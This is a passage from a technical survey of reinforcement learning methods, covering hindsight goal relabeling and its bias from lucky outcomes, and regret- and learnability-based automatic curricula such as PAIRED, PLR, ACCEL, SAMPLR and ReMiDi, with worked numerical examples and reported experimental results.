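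The same count gives a 63/66 chance, about 0.95, that the door leads to B. The two estimates add up to 1.75, although the agent can't enter both rooms at once. The sum exceeds 1 because the system doesn't record some failures. When the agent asks for B and arrives in B, the system stores four successes for B, but no record that the door failed to lead to A.

More experience doesn't help, because 20,000 trips would give the same ratio as 20. Making fewer copies per trip lowers the estimate for A from 0.88 with eight copies to 0.68 with two and 0.56 with one, and both of the lower estimates lead the agent to choose the corridor. But the method learns quickly because of the copies.

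The size of the error also depends on why the agent used the door. If it had gone through only when asked for B, every record labeled A would be a success and the estimate would be 1. The estimate would be 0.68 if it had gone through only when asked for A. An agent that keeps choosing the door to reach A therefore collects failures that lower the estimate. In this example, though, the door remains a good way to reach B, and the estimate falls below 0.70 only if more than nine in ten trips were attempts to reach A.

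If the door always led to A, or always to B, the relabeled copies would agree with the real attempts and the estimates would be correct. Blier and Ollivier's theorem covers this case.

Their counterexample for the other case is an action that moves the agent to a random place and freezes it there permanently. They prove that relabeling overestimates the value of this action for every goal, and in their experiment the agent learned to choose it every time. If there are 100 places, the action reaches the requested one 1% of the time. If the action is tried equally often for every goal, counting records as in the door example gives an estimate of about 80%.

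The theorem also assumes ordinary one-step updates. Some methods add up rewards over several steps so that the effects of a success spread faster. *Bias Resilient Multi-Step Off-Policy Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Wu and Chen, 2023) shows that this creates a separate bias, even in a deterministic environment, because the stored steps include actions that the current policy would not take.

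### Correcting for luck

*USHER* keeps the relabeled goals but changes how much each record counts. Schramm, Granados and colleagues (2022), in *USHER*, call the underlying problem survivorship bias: if an accident stops a robot from reaching a goal, the system will not pick that goal when it relabels the attempt. They therefore mix in goals drawn at random, whatever the outcome, so that some of the missing failures appear in the data. Then they weight each record by

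W = f(g | s, a) / [α · f(g | s, a) + (1 − α) · f(g | s′)]

Here f(g | s, a) is the probability that relabeling would pick goal g after action a in state s, f(g | s′) is the same probability once the next state s′ is known, and α is the share of goals drawn at random.

In the door example, suppose half the records labeled A have randomly drawn goals, so α = 0.5, and 30% of those records are successes. The other half come from relabeling and are all successes, so the overall success rate is 65%. Before the agent goes through the door, the probability that relabeling will pick A is 0.3. Afterwards it is 1 if the agent is in A and 0 if it is in B. Each success therefore gets a weight of 0.3/0.65 = 0.46 and each failure gets 0.3/0.15 = 2. The weighted success rate is 0.65 × 0.46 = 0.30, which is correct.

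Schramm and colleagues tested this on several simulated robots. A car trained with ordinary relabeling learned to run a red light, while the one trained with *USHER* waited. In another task, a robot had to throw a ball to a target, with a 50% chance of wind. It succeeded 75% of the time with *USHER* and 55% with ordinary relabeling. On the robot-arm tasks, which involve little randomness, the two methods did about equally well. On a physical robot whose short route was sometimes blocked, *USHER* reached six of ten goals and ordinary relabeling reached four, but there were too few trials to conclude much.

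The correction has several drawbacks. The probabilities f are unknown, so another part of the network has to learn them, and each training update needs about 2.5 times as many network evaluations. The proof also assumes that the agent sees everything relevant to what happens next, but the agent could not see the wind. Large weights make learning erratic, so Schramm and colleagues limited them to a range from 1/(1 + c) to 1 + c. Performance was best with c at about 0.3, although this leaves some of the bias. In the door example, that limit would give an estimate of 0.52 for room A, which is still too high but low enough for the agent to choose the corridor.

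Blier and Ollivier's own solution does not relabel goals. At each step, their algorithm makes one update for the goal the agent has just reached and another for a goal drawn independently of what happened. It is unbiased even when outcomes are random, but its updates vary more than those of hindsight relabeling, and it learns less efficiently in deterministic environments. Schramm and colleagues found that a version of it struggled for this reason on the task with the freezing action.

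*ARCHER* (Lanka and Wu, 2018) instead attributes the bias to treating an attempt at one goal as a record of what the policy would have done if given another. The policy would often have acted differently. The paper's remedy is to make relabeled rewards larger than real ones, which pushes the policy to take the recorded actions. In simulations of a robot arm reaching for a target and a robot finger turning a spinner, this sped up learning, and making the relabeled rewards smaller slowed it down. In some experiments, ordinary relabeling caught up later.

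Larger rewards for relabeled successes don't correct for luck. If a relabeled success earns 2 and a real one earns 1, the estimated value of the door for reaching A rises from 0.79 to (3 + 48)/34 = 1.5. The estimate for the corridor rises by about the same factor, because most of its recorded successes are relabeled too. The agent still takes the door, and its estimates no longer correspond to chances of success. The designer also has to tune the two reward sizes.

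### Imitating lucky successes

The same mistake occurs in methods that imitate past successes without estimating values. A Decision Transformer, for example, learns to predict the agent's action from the situation and the total reward the agent went on to collect. The designer then specifies a high reward, and the agent takes the action that usually preceded such a reward in the data.

Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, illustrate the problem with a choice between a safe action and two gambles. The safe action always earns 1. One gamble earns 1 half the time but averages −2.5 because its losses are large. If the data contain each action equally often, this gamble accounts for a third of the attempts that earned exactly 1, and the safe action accounts for the other two thirds. An agent asked for a reward of 1 copies these proportions, so it averages −2.5 × 1/3 +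 1 × 2/3 ≈ −0.17.

Imitation can do less damage than overestimated values. Suppose an agent has used the door and the corridor equally often, and has reached A 30 times by the door for every 100 times by the corridor. An imitator given A as its goal then takes the door 23% of the time and reaches A in 84% of its attempts, whereas the agent with overestimated values always takes the door and succeeds in 30%. But the imitator will never learn to avoid the door, however much data it has.

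Paster and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data, an agent trained by this kind of imitation reliably achieves what the designer asks for if and only if knowing that an attempt achieved it gives no information about how the chance events turned out. Arriving in A by the door fails this condition, because it shows that the door happened to lead there.

Their remedy, ESPER, sorts past attempts into groups. One network assigns the groups, and training penalises it if its assignments help a second network predict the outcome of chance events, so the groups have to reflect what the agent did. ESPER then replaces each attempt's reward with the average for its group, so a lucky gamble gets the label −2.5 instead of 1.

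Paster and colleagues tested ESPER on a version of the puzzle game 2048 in which the agent earns a point for making a tile worth 128. The ordinary imitator averaged at most 0.57 points per game, while ESPER averaged 0.81. Training the ordinary imitator on all five million frames instead of 5% of them made no difference. However, ESPER needs a good model of how the environment behaves, and its method of training two networks against each other can be unstable. Paster and colleagues tested it only with rewards as targets, and they warn that averaging may not suit other goals, such as pictures of a desired scene.

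### Practice at the wrong goals

Relabeling changes what the agent practises even when no chance is involved. If four relabeled copies are stored alongside each original transition, 80% of the records have goals that the agent reached, whether or not it was aiming for them. An agent that has never reached a requested goal can therefore have a memory in which most records come from attempts marked as successful. To measure its progress on the task, the designer has to test it on the requested goals alone.

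Andrychowicz and colleagues describe the benefit of relabeling as an implicit curriculum. At first the agent reaches only easy goals, so it practises those. As it improves, it reaches harder goals and practises those. Nobody has to estimate how difficult each goal is or choose where the agent starts.

But the relabeled goals follow what the agent can already do, which may not lead to what the designer wants. If a robot arm misses the box, the box stays where it was, and relabeling stores the attempt as a success at leaving it there. This could become a problem when the task is to hold the box in the air. Andrychowicz and colleagues could not at first train any policy for that task without starting half the episodes with the box already in the gripper. This is probably because an arm that can't grasp leaves the box on the table, so all its relabeled goals are there too. They later found that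 training also worked from ordinary starts if some of the requested goals were on the table and others in the air.

Blier and Ollivier's theorem doesn't rule out this problem. It addresses whether the updates are correct on average, but a network of limited size may still be less accurate for goals it rarely trains on.

Li, Pinto and Abbeel (2020), in *Generalized Hindsight for Reinforcement Learning*, choose the new task more carefully. Their tasks are reward functions that can combine several aims, such as reaching a place, avoiding an obstacle and saving energy. The method is based on inverse reinforcement learning, which infers what someone wants from how they behave. It draws candidate tasks at random, scores the new attempt and many earlier ones on each task, and picks the task on which the new attempt ranks highest against the earlier ones. If a robot took a curved path, for example,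 the method might pick a task with an obstacle inside the curve, where going straight would have been a mistake.

Comparing the attempt with others keeps the method from choosing the same task every time, whatever the agent did, just because that task always gives higher rewards. In five simulated environments, choosing tasks this way led to better final performance than choosing them at random or not relabeling. It takes a lot of computation, though, because the system has to score every new attempt and up to 500 old ones on many tasks. A version that needs less computation compares the reward with the agent's own estimate of what it would normally get on each task, which works only if that estimate is accurate.

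Neither version corrects for luck. A lucky trip through the door reaches A faster than any trip along the corridor, so it ranks highly as an example of how to reach A.

### When the system misjudges which goal the agent reached

Hindsight relabeling also relies on the function m(s) to identify the goal correctly. In simulation, the program has access to the box's exact position. Outside simulation, m(s) may depend on a camera. Suppose the camera always places the box 10 cm to the left of its true position. Relabeling with these measurements would teach the agent to put the box 10 cm to the right of the requested spot. Its records would be consistent with each other, and it would score 100% by its own measure, even though every placement was 10 cm off.

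The function can also leave out part of what the designer wants. In Wu and Chen's example, an object slides through the goal position without stopping. They don't count this as a success, but a function based only on position would. More practice or a correction for chance would not fix either of these mistakes, because the error is in the definition of success.

### Language models that rewrite failures

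For agents built on language models, the goal is usually a written request, so there is no simple formula for m(s). A language model must read the record of a failed attempt and write a request that the attempt would have satisfied. *AgentHER* (Ding, 2026) gives the example of an agent that compares seven suppliers and finds none within the price limit, though one is just above it. The record is still a good example of how to compare prices.

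*Sample-Efficient Online Learning in LM Agents via Hindsight Trajectory Rewriting* (Hu, Van Durme and colleagues, 2025) presents ECHO, a method that also rewrites the steps. After each attempt, the language model lists goals it could have achieved and writes short instructions for each. In one case, the agent failed to pick up a grey key but passed a grey star on the way, so the model wrote instructions for fetching the star. The agent reads these instructions in later attempts, and its network does not change. If a goal has two sets of instructions, ECHO keeps the shorter one.

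Hu and colleagues tested ECHO in small worlds described in text, with four rooms and four objects, where everything returned to its starting place after each attempt. With ECHO, the agent earned 80% more reward on average than a basic agent, and 42% more than the next best method. In a second test, the agent had to answer questions by contacting simulated colleagues. ECHO used about 1.6 fewer messages per question than the basic agent, but another method answered slightly more questions correctly.

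Since ECHO invents steps that the agent never took, some of its successes could be false. Hu and colleagues checked 40 sets of instructions from the first test by giving them to the agent, which reached the goal 34 times. Two of the six failures were due to impossible steps, a rate of about 5% in a small sample, and in the other four the agent did not follow the instructions. False instructions could also be hard to remove, because ECHO keeps a short wrong version over a longer correct one. Hu and colleagues acknowledge this risk but say they saw it very rarely, since the model can decline to propose a goal.

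Ding's method keeps the steps unchanged and rewrites only the request, then uses the result to train the model. One language model discards hopeless attempts, lists what each of the others achieved, writes a new request and rates its confidence in the match. A second language model, from a different developer, checks the result. Ding then had three people rate samples from WebArena, a set of tasks on simulated websites. They judged the following shares of the accepted requests to be false:

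| Checks | False relabels |
|---|---|
| Two models | 2.9% |
| One model | 5.9% |
| No minimum confidence | 15.0% |

The first two figures correspond to only about four false requests out of 137 and ten out of 169, so the benefit of the second model is uncertain. On ToolBench, a set of tasks that involve calling software tools, the false share was 4.0% with two models and 7.7% with one.

Ding trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, and tested it on 200 WebArena tasks not used in training. The model completed 17.8% after training only on successful attempts and 26.5% after relabeled failures were added. Without the minimum confidence for labels, it completed 22.3%, so accurate labels seem to matter. But it still completed 20.4% when failed attempts were paired with random requests, so some of the improvement probably came from other parts of the training.

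Relabeling could make practice drift towards easier goals. About 31% of the failed WebArena attempts broke a condition in the request, such as a price limit. Relabeling can turn these attempts into successes by dropping the condition, which is often the difficult part. Ding told the model to keep the new request as complex as the original, and found that the relabeled requests covered 14 of 18 types of task, compared with 11 for the successful attempts. This suggests that relabeling didn't narrow the range of tasks, but it doesn't show whether the tasks became easier. The better results on unseen tasks suggest that any drift did less harm than the extra examples did good. Ding still advises users of the method to watch for changes in the mix of goals.

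The human ratings are also limited because they measure whether an attempt satisfied the new request, not whether the same approach would work again. If an agent happened to find a product on the first page of search results, raters would accept the attempt as a valid example even if the product usually appears on page ten. Hu and colleagues reran their instructions, but in worlds that always restarted in the same state, so luck could have little effect.

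*Improving Language Agents through BREW* (2025) describes a system that reruns the agent on each relabeled task and uses the results to build a store of written advice. Relabeling raised the share of successful attempts from half to about two thirds, as would happen if the system kept every failure and added a successful version of it. The second run doesn't always repeat the first, which the paper presents as a source of new material for the advice. The system could also detect luck by running each relabeled task several times and recording how often the agent succeeds.

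## Automatic curricula that choose tasks by estimated difficulty or regret

An automatic curriculum selects the tasks an agent practises, whereas hindsight relabeling trains it on whatever it happens to achieve. A procedure called the teacher proposes tasks, an agent called the student trains on them, and a score computed from the student's results determines which tasks come next. The student still learns from the task reward, so a poorly chosen score doesn't reward strange behaviour. But it may lead the student to spend most of its training on tasks that teach it nothing, or on a mix of tasks that teaches it the wrong habits.

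Much of this research goes by the name of unsupervised environment design, which Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, introduced. The designer supplies an environment with some settings left open, such as the positions of the walls in a maze. Filling in the settings gives a level. Training then repeats a loop:

1. The teacher generates new levels or takes old ones from a store.
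2. The student attempts them and usually trains on the results.
3. The teacher computes a score for each level from these attempts.
4. Levels with high scores come up more often, or the teacher itself learns to build levels that score highly.

Two simpler approaches do not measure what the student can learn. Domain randomization picks level settings at random, so many levels are too easy or too hard. A minimax teacher receives reward when the student does badly, and the surest way to make the student fail is to build levels that nobody can solve. In maze experiments by Dennis and colleagues, such a teacher put the goal where the student could not reach it.

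### Scores from success and failure

The most direct score is the student's success rate p on a level. A teacher can keep only the levels where p lies between two limits, such as 10% and 90%. But someone has to choose the limits, and they may not suit another environment. One system for training a simulated two-legged walker kept only the terrains where the walker's return was between 50 and 300.

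Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024), in *No Regrets*, use a formula without limits, which they take from earlier work:

learnability = p(1 − p)

Learnability is p(1 − p), where p is the chance that an attempt produces a success the student can learn from, and 1 − p is how much the student could still improve. It is 0.25 at a success rate of 50%, 0.09 at 10% or 90%, and zero if the student always or never succeeds.

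Learning progress, which an exploring agent can use as a reward, can also serve as a score for tasks:

score = recent average return − earlier average return

Teacher-Student Curriculum Learning chooses tasks by the slope of the student's recent returns. *Prioritized Level Replay* (Jiang, Grefenstette and Rocktäschel, 2020) tested it on Procgen, a set of 16 games with generated levels. On new levels, students trained with this method averaged 103% of the score of students trained on randomly chosen levels, a difference within the margin of error. In one game, StarPilot, they did significantly worse. Part of the difficulty is that measuring a slope takes many attempts. If a student succeeds half the time, and the teacher compares 20 attempts with the next 20, chance alone typically moves the measured success rate by about 16 percentage points.

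Asymmetric self-play gets its tasks from a second agent, which carries out a task and challenges the student to do the same. Dennis and colleagues describe the aim as finding the simplest task that the student cannot yet complete. A score with this effect is

score = max(0, student's time − demonstrator's time)

If attempts stop after 50 steps, a task the student fails scores 45 if the demonstrator completes it in 5 steps and 30 if the demonstrator takes 20. The demonstrator therefore prefers easy tasks among those the student fails. The demonstration also shows that the task is possible, although in a world with chance events the demonstrator might just have been lucky. Dennis and colleagues also consider the method limited because it finds new things to do in an existing environment but doesn't build new environments.

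### Regret between two students

Regret is the gap between the best return any policy could get on a level and the return the student gets. It is zero on impossible levels, where even the best policy fails, and on mastered levels, where the student already does as well as possible. But to compute regret, the teacher would need the best policy for every level.

Dennis and colleagues replace the best policy with a second student. Their method, PAIRED, trains a protagonist, which is the agent the designer wants, an antagonist, and an adversary that builds the levels. After the adversary has built a level, both students play it several times, and the estimated regret is

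regret ≈ antagonist's best return − protagonist's average return

The adversary and the antagonist receive this number as their reward, and the protagonist receives its negative. The adversary gains nothing from an unsolvable level, since both students fail it. If students earn more for finishing quickly, the adversary gains most from the easiest level that the antagonist can solve and the protagonist can't, because the antagonist's return is highest on that level. As the protagonist learns, the adversary has to build harder levels.

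Dennis and colleagues proved that if this game settles into an equilibrium, where neither side can gain by changing its strategy alone, the protagonist follows a minimax regret policy, which makes its largest regret on any level as small as possible. If some policy can succeed on every solvable level, and rewards for success are clearly higher than those for failure, a minimax regret policy will also succeed on all of them. Researchers have also proposed minimax regret as a way to keep agents from learning the wrong goal. However, training may never reach the equilibrium.

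On a hand-designed labyrinth that none of the agents had seen, the PAIRED agent succeeded in 40% of trials, compared with 10% for an agent trained by a minimax adversary and 0% for one trained on random levels. On a harder maze, the PAIRED agent succeeded in 18% of trials and the other two in 0%.

But the adversary can also raise its reward by helping the antagonist. Dharna and colleagues describe a trial in which Dennis and colleagues applied PAIRED to robot control, letting the adversary change the resistance of the robot's joints while a student was moving. The adversary appeared to tell the two students apart, applying noticeably stronger forces to the protagonist and making the task easier for the antagonist. Training failed. The estimated regret was high, but it measured how differently the adversary treated the students rather than how much the protagonist had left to learn.

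The researchers never established how the adversary told the students apart. The students may have begun to move differently, so that the robot's position revealed which one was in control. The antagonist might even have learned to return to positions that the adversary could recognise, but this is speculation. In the mazes, the adversary could not respond to the students' movements because it placed every wall before either student started. Forces applied during an attempt don't always cause the problem, though. The original PAIRED experiments also included a simulated hopping robot whose joints the adversary could push at every step, and there PAIRED produced a more robust agent than minimax training did.

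### Estimating regret from the student's own errors

Most later methods drop the second student and estimate regret from the student's value function V(s), which predicts the return it will get from state s. At each step, the error in this prediction is

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

A positive δ means things went better than the student expected. A standard advantage estimate, Aₜ, sums the errors from step t onwards, giving later ones less weight. Prioritized Level Replay (PLR) scores a level by the average absolute value of Aₜ. Jiang and colleagues reason that a level far beyond the student's ability produces steady failure, which the student soon learns to predict, while a level at the edge of its ability gives mixed results, so the errors stay large until the student masters it.

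PLR ranks the levels it has tried by their most recent scores. It mostly replays high-ranked levels, but it reserves a share of replays for levels whose scores are out of date. With the settings that worked best on Procgen, the probability of choosing a level by score is proportional to 1/rank¹⁰, so the top level gets about 99.9% of the score-based replays until its score changes. Jiang and colleagues therefore warn that replay will narrow to a few levels unless a level's score falls as the student revisits it.

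On Procgen, students trained with PLR achieved 128% of the return of students trained on randomly chosen levels, with significant gains in 10 of the 16 games. In two sets of grid mazes, PLR moved from easy levels to hard ones without difficulty labels.

The original PLR lacked PAIRED's guarantee. *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design* (2021) introduced robust PLR, a modified version that provides one at equilibrium. Robust PLR scores new random levels but trains the student only on levels it has selected for replay.

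Random generation rarely produces a good hard level when a level has many settings. *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design* (2022) presents ACCEL, which makes small changes, such as adding or removing a wall, to levels that already score highly, and keeps the edited levels that also score highly. Starting from empty rooms, it built mazes with more walls and longer solutions than other methods. Its students solved nearly all the test mazes, while PLR's students solved fewer than 80%. ACCEL assumes that a small change to a level causes only a small change in regret. This is plausible for most walls, but a single wall that closes the last path to the goal makes a maze impossible.

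### What the estimates actually measure

Two estimates have become standard. Positive value loss, which ACCEL uses, averages only the positive advantages. Maximum Monte Carlo compares the student's expectations with the best return it has ever had on the level:

positive value loss = average of max(Aₜ, 0)

maximum Monte Carlo = average of (best return so far − V(sₜ))

Rutherford and colleagues checked both Maximum Monte Carlo and positive value loss in JaxNav, a simulation in which a wheeled robot navigates to a goal using laser distance readings. They collected 2,500 levels on which a trained student's success rates were spread evenly from 0 to 100%. Maximum Monte Carlo was uncorrelated with learnability and slightly correlated with success rate, so it gave slightly higher scores to levels that the student could already solve. Positive value loss was weakly correlated with learnability,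 but so noisy that it ranked many mastered levels as highly as useful ones.

The formulas are not far off in principle. Consider a level with a single step that gives 1 for success and 0 for failure. If the student succeeds with probability p and estimates this correctly, it does better than expected by 1 − p in a fraction p of its attempts, so positive value loss averages p(1 − p). Rutherford and colleagues suspect that the problem was poor value estimates, because the robot sees only a small part of its surroundings.

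They therefore measured p directly. Their method, Sampling for Learnability, by default tests the student on 5,000 random levels, keeps the 1,000 with the highest learnability, then trains on an equal mix of these and random levels for a while before repeating the search. To test robustness, they generated 10,000 solvable levels and measured each student's success rate on the levels where it did worst. In the single-robot version of JaxNav, all the methods had similar average success, but Sampling for Learnability did clearly better on the worst levels. It also outperformed the other methods with four robots.

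Rutherford and colleagues also tested a teacher that was restricted to solvable levels and scored them by 1 − p, which is close to true regret. It did as well as their own method, so the experiment doesn't count against regret itself. When the same teacher could choose from all levels, it performed poorly because it favored impossible ones.

*Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (Mead, Lacerda and colleagues, 2026) reports another weakness of regret estimates, found in mazes with a key and a locked door. In most random mazes, the student can walk around the door. In a few, the door blocks the only route and the student has to fetch the key first. The two standard estimates, positive value loss and maximum Monte Carlo, tend to miss these hard levels. Positive value loss is high where the student does better than expected, but the student usually does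 worse than expected on a hard level. Maximum Monte Carlo is high only if the student makes at least one good attempt, which is also unlikely.

Mead and colleagues propose a score based on disappointment, called Maximised Negative Advantage. For a stretch of n steps, it is

highest estimated return during the stretch − estimated return at its end

where each estimate includes the reward collected so far. The full score averages this over starting points and lengths. Suppose the student sees the goal through a gap and expects a return of 0.8, then finds the way blocked and expects 0.1. The drop of 0.7 suggests that a better policy could have done more with the opportunity, while positive value loss would ignore it.

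This score can be misleading because the student's predictions may be too high. If the goal is walled in, the student can still predict 0.8 when it sees the goal, so the impossible level gets a high score. Mead and colleagues therefore set the score to zero for any level that the student has never solved. This also removes hard levels that the student could learn to solve. If the student succeeds on 1% of attempts, there is about a 90% chance that it will fail ten times in a row and the level will score zero.

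Even so, the new score improved both PLR and ACCEL. On the mazes with keys, PLR did extremely badly with the standard estimates but was the best of the existing methods with the new score. Sampling for Learnability did poorly there, although it had done best in JaxNav. Mead and colleagues suggest that the final outcome of an attempt isn't enough to identify a useful level when some levels contain an extra step such as fetching a key. Useful levels were also rare among the randomly generated ones. In larger mazes, the best results came from a teacher that learned to build each maze while the student explored it, though this took about four times as much computing time as PLR. This teacher had only one student, so it couldn't favour one student over another as the adversary in the robot trial could.

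### A level decided by a coin flip

All these scores can fail if success depends on chance. Suppose a level has one button, and pressing it has an independent 50% chance of opening the exit on each attempt. The student's success rate stays at 50% throughout training, so the level's learnability stays at 0.25, the highest possible, even though there is nothing to learn.

An ordinary level that the student solves half the time initially gets the same score as the coin-flip level. Practice raises the student's success rate on the ordinary level, and its score falls to 0.05 when that rate reaches 95%. The coin-flip level stays at the top of the list because practice doesn't change the student's success rate there.

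The other estimates are only slightly better. The table assumes that success earns a reward of 1, the student correctly expects 0.5, and each student in PAIRED makes four attempts. The last column shows the highest score the same formula could give a one-step level if the student's expectations were accurate.

| Score | Coin-flip level | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|
| True regret | 0 | 1 |
| Learnability | 0.25 | 0.25 |
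| Average size of value error (PLR) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Positive value loss (ACCEL) | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Maximum Monte Carlo | 0.5 | almost 1 |
| Gap between two students (PAIRED) | 0.44 | 1 |

When a fair coin toss decides a task, true regret is zero because every policy, including the best, wins half the time. PAIRED still estimates positive regret on average for two equally good students, because it compares the antagonist's best attempt with the protagonist's average. With four attempts, the antagonist wins at least once 94% of the time, so the estimated regret averages 0.94 − 0.5 = 0.44. A learning-progress score based on the slope of returns would avoid this task in the long run because the slope averages zero, but any single measurement is noisy.

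This is the noisy TV problem with tasks in place of observations. A coin-flip task gets a learnability score similar to that of a half-learned skill because both produce mixed results, although practice can improve only the skill. Unlike the agent in the noisy TV problem, the student has no reason to seek out the coin flip. It gets the task because the teacher assigns it, so the main harm is wasted training.

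Coin-flip levels can waste a considerable share of training. Suppose 10% of random levels are coin flips. A sample of 5,000 contains about 500 of them, and if they all make the top 1,000, they fill half of that list. Sampling for Learnability takes half of its training levels from the list and half at random, so coin flips make up 0.5 × 50% + 0.5 × 10% = 30% of training.

Rutherford and colleagues say their method applies only to deterministic environments with two outcomes, which rules out the coin. For tasks with graded rewards, they suggest using the variance of the student's returns on the same level. That would extend the method to more tasks, but the problem would remain, since a level with a random prize has high variance however well the student plays.

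### Regret that no student can reduce

A coin toss that the program repeats at every attempt adds nothing to true regret, but one whose result is fixed as a hidden part of the level can. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of two T-shaped mazes that look identical to the student. The goal is at the left end in one and at the right end in the other. The correct turn earns 1 and the wrong one −1. A student that guesses averages 0 in each maze, while the best policy for either maze on its own earns 1. The student's regret is therefore 1 in each maze, and no single policy can lower it in both.

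Suppose the teacher can also choose ordinary mazes, which give 0.9 for reaching the goal, so that regret there is at most 0.9 even for a student that never gets out. A teacher that maximises regret then ends up using only the T-mazes, and the student learns nothing about ordinary ones. Beukman and colleagues call this regret stagnation. The student meets the definition of a minimax regret policy, because its worst regret can't fall below 1, but so does a student that also solves every ordinary maze.

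Learnability doesn't fully solve this problem either. A student that guesses succeeds 50% of the time in each T-maze, so both mazes get the highest learnability score.

When robust PLR used the true regret in experiments, it trained students almost entirely on T-mazes, and they did poorly on ordinary mazes. Beukman and colleagues found the same pattern when the teacher could blindfold the student. In another test, the student had to pull the one correct lever out of 64, and the teacher could reveal or hide the answer. A correct pull earned 1 and a wrong one −1, or 10 and −10 if the answer was hidden. Guessing a hidden answer earns about −9.7 on average, which is 19.7 below the best possible reward, so the regret is 19.7. With the answer visible, the regret is at most 2. The teacher almost always hid the answer, and the students didn't learn to pull the correct lever even when they could see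 which it was.

The proposed remedy, Bayesian level-perfect minimax regret, plays the game in rounds:

1. Find a minimax regret policy and the levels its teacher uses.
2. Fix the student's behaviour in every situation that can arise on those levels.
3. Remove those levels, and minimise the worst regret on the rest by changing only the behaviour that is still free.
4. Repeat until no levels are left.

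In the example, the student first learns to guess in the T-mazes. The teacher can then no longer choose them, so it chooses the ordinary mazes instead. These look different, so learning to solve them doesn't change what the student does in a T-maze. Beukman and colleagues prove that a new round never increases the worst regret on the remaining levels and leaves the regret on earlier levels unchanged.

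Their algorithm, ReMiDi, approximates this with a few rounds of fixed length. Students trained with it did better on ordinary mazes than those trained with robust PLR, and always pulled the right lever when the answer was visible. But the algorithm requires knowing whether a situation could have arisen on an earlier level. The researchers could compute this exactly in their small tests, but a designer usually can't. They also built the tests to have regret that no student could reduce, and acknowledge that such regret has not been a major problem in earlier benchmarks. One reason they give is that the usual estimates of regret are inaccurate, so better estimates could make stagnation more common.

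A similar pattern has since appeared without such a design. Obando-Ceron, Mayor and colleagues (2026), in *Training Stability under Adaptive Curricula*, trained students with PLR on Kinetix, a large collection of generated physics tasks. In the most complex version, PLR kept giving high priority to levels with low success rates and low learnability. They compare this with regret stagnation but don't show that the regret was irreducible. The student may instead have lost some of its ability to learn, since its network weights had grown very large and its value estimates had become less accurate at separating good outcomes from bad ones.

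Limiting the size of the student network's weights and changing how it predicts values improved the results of PLR, ACCEL and Sampling for Learnability, without changing how the teachers chose levels. This doesn't prove that large weights caused the students to stagnate. But a high score on a level the student keeps failing doesn't show that the level is unlearnable, because a student trained with changes like these might learn it.

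### When the practice mix differs from the real one

A curriculum can also mislead the student even when every level is worth practising. It has to show some situations more often than they occur in reality, and a student that can't see which situation it is in learns to expect the training frequencies. Jiang, Dennis and colleagues (2022), in *Grounding Aleatoric Uncertainty for Unsupervised Environment Design*, call this curriculum-induced covariate shift.

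In one example game, the student crosses up to eight rooms and then eats an apple or a banana. Only one fruit is correct, and the student can't tell which. The apple is correct 70% of the time. Eating the correct fruit gives a reward of 3 if it's the apple and 10 if it's the banana. Always eating the apple therefore earns 0.7 × 3 = 2.1 on average, and always eating the banana earns 0.3 × 10 = 3. The banana is the better choice unless the apple is correct more than about 77% of the time.

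A teacher that maximises regret disturbs these frequencies. If the student always eats the banana, all its regret is on apple levels, so the teacher shows more of those. Once the student switches to apples, the regret moves to the banana levels. In the experiment, the correct fruit alternated between apple and banana under robust PLR, and its students did worst. Students trained on random levels saw the right frequencies, but their return levelled off at about 1.0 because they struggled to get through the rooms.

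The shift does no harm when the student can see what has changed. For example, training on too many long mazes doesn't give the student a false belief about the maze in front of it. The shift can cause harm when it affects hidden or random features, such as which fruit is correct, because the best action then depends on how common each possibility is.

The simplest correction is to let the curriculum choose the number of rooms but always draw the correct fruit at its real frequency. Jiang and colleagues call this naive grounding, and it worked well in the fruit game, but it gives the student little practice with rare dangers. Their example is a car on a road with black ice, which the driver can't see. The car may never learn to handle ice if it is as rare in training as in reality, but if the teacher adds a lot of it, the car may learn to drive very slowly on dry roads.

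Their method, SAMPLR, lets the teacher choose icy tracks but corrects each training step:

1. The car drives on the track that the teacher chose.
2. At each step, the system works out how likely ice is, given what the car has experienced so far and how common ice really is.
3. A second simulator starts from the same position and speed, with ice placed according to those probabilities, and carries out the car's action.
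4. The student learns from the outcome in the second simulator.

The car therefore gets into the skids and odd positions that ice causes, but learns what to do next assuming ice is as common as it really is. Jiang and colleagues tested the cars on Formula 1 tracks that were longer and more complex than the training tracks. The table shows average returns, which are higher for cars that get further and drive faster.

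| Ice on the track | Random levels | Robust PLR | Naive grounding | SAMPLR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Realistic (about 6% on average) | 581 | 543 | 618 | 616 |
| 20% | 332 | 323 | 363 | 393 |
| 40% | 95 | 43 | 75 | 195 |
| 60% | −76 | −115 | −79 | −1 |
| 80% | −131 | −151 | −139 | −111 |

SAMPLR matched naive grounding in realistic conditions and did better on icy tracks. Robust PLR had the lowest average everywhere because it had shown the cars less ice than random selection did, not because it had made them too cautious. Jiang and colleagues suggest that estimated regret is higher on dry tracks because they allow higher returns. A designer who knew only that the curriculum favours difficult levels would have expected it to show the cars more ice.

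The correction needs a simulator that can restart from any state, as well as the real frequencies, which may be unknown in an open-ended setting. It also assumes that the curriculum never completely drops a kind of level that occurs in reality. Beukman and colleagues point out that regret stagnation breaks this assumption, because the teacher can end up using only levels with irreducible regret.

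### Levels that a language model writes as code

The teachers described so far choose values for settings that a person has left open. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (Mitsides, Faldor and Cully, 2026) instead has a language model write each level as a short program. The student's real task is Craftax, a game in which the student gathers resources, makes tools and fights monsters in a large generated world. A program can place objects, give the student equipment, change the rules of combat, and set a goal made up of the game's achievements.

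DiCode creates new levels by varying earlier ones. An earlier level is eligible if the student solves it at least half the time but does not yet solve any of its variants even a quarter of the time. DiCode favours eligible levels with high learnability. A language model reads a description of the chosen level and the student's results, then writes a new variant. The game checks whether the student has reached the goal, so the language model does not judge success on the levels it writes.

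The learnability score still went wrong because the student ignored the goals. It pursued the many easy rewards that Craftax gives early on, such as those for eating or collecting materials, so its success rate on a level was low even if the goal was well within its ability. The language model could not distinguish a level that was too hard from one whose goal the student was ignoring, and might have made the next level easier for no reason.

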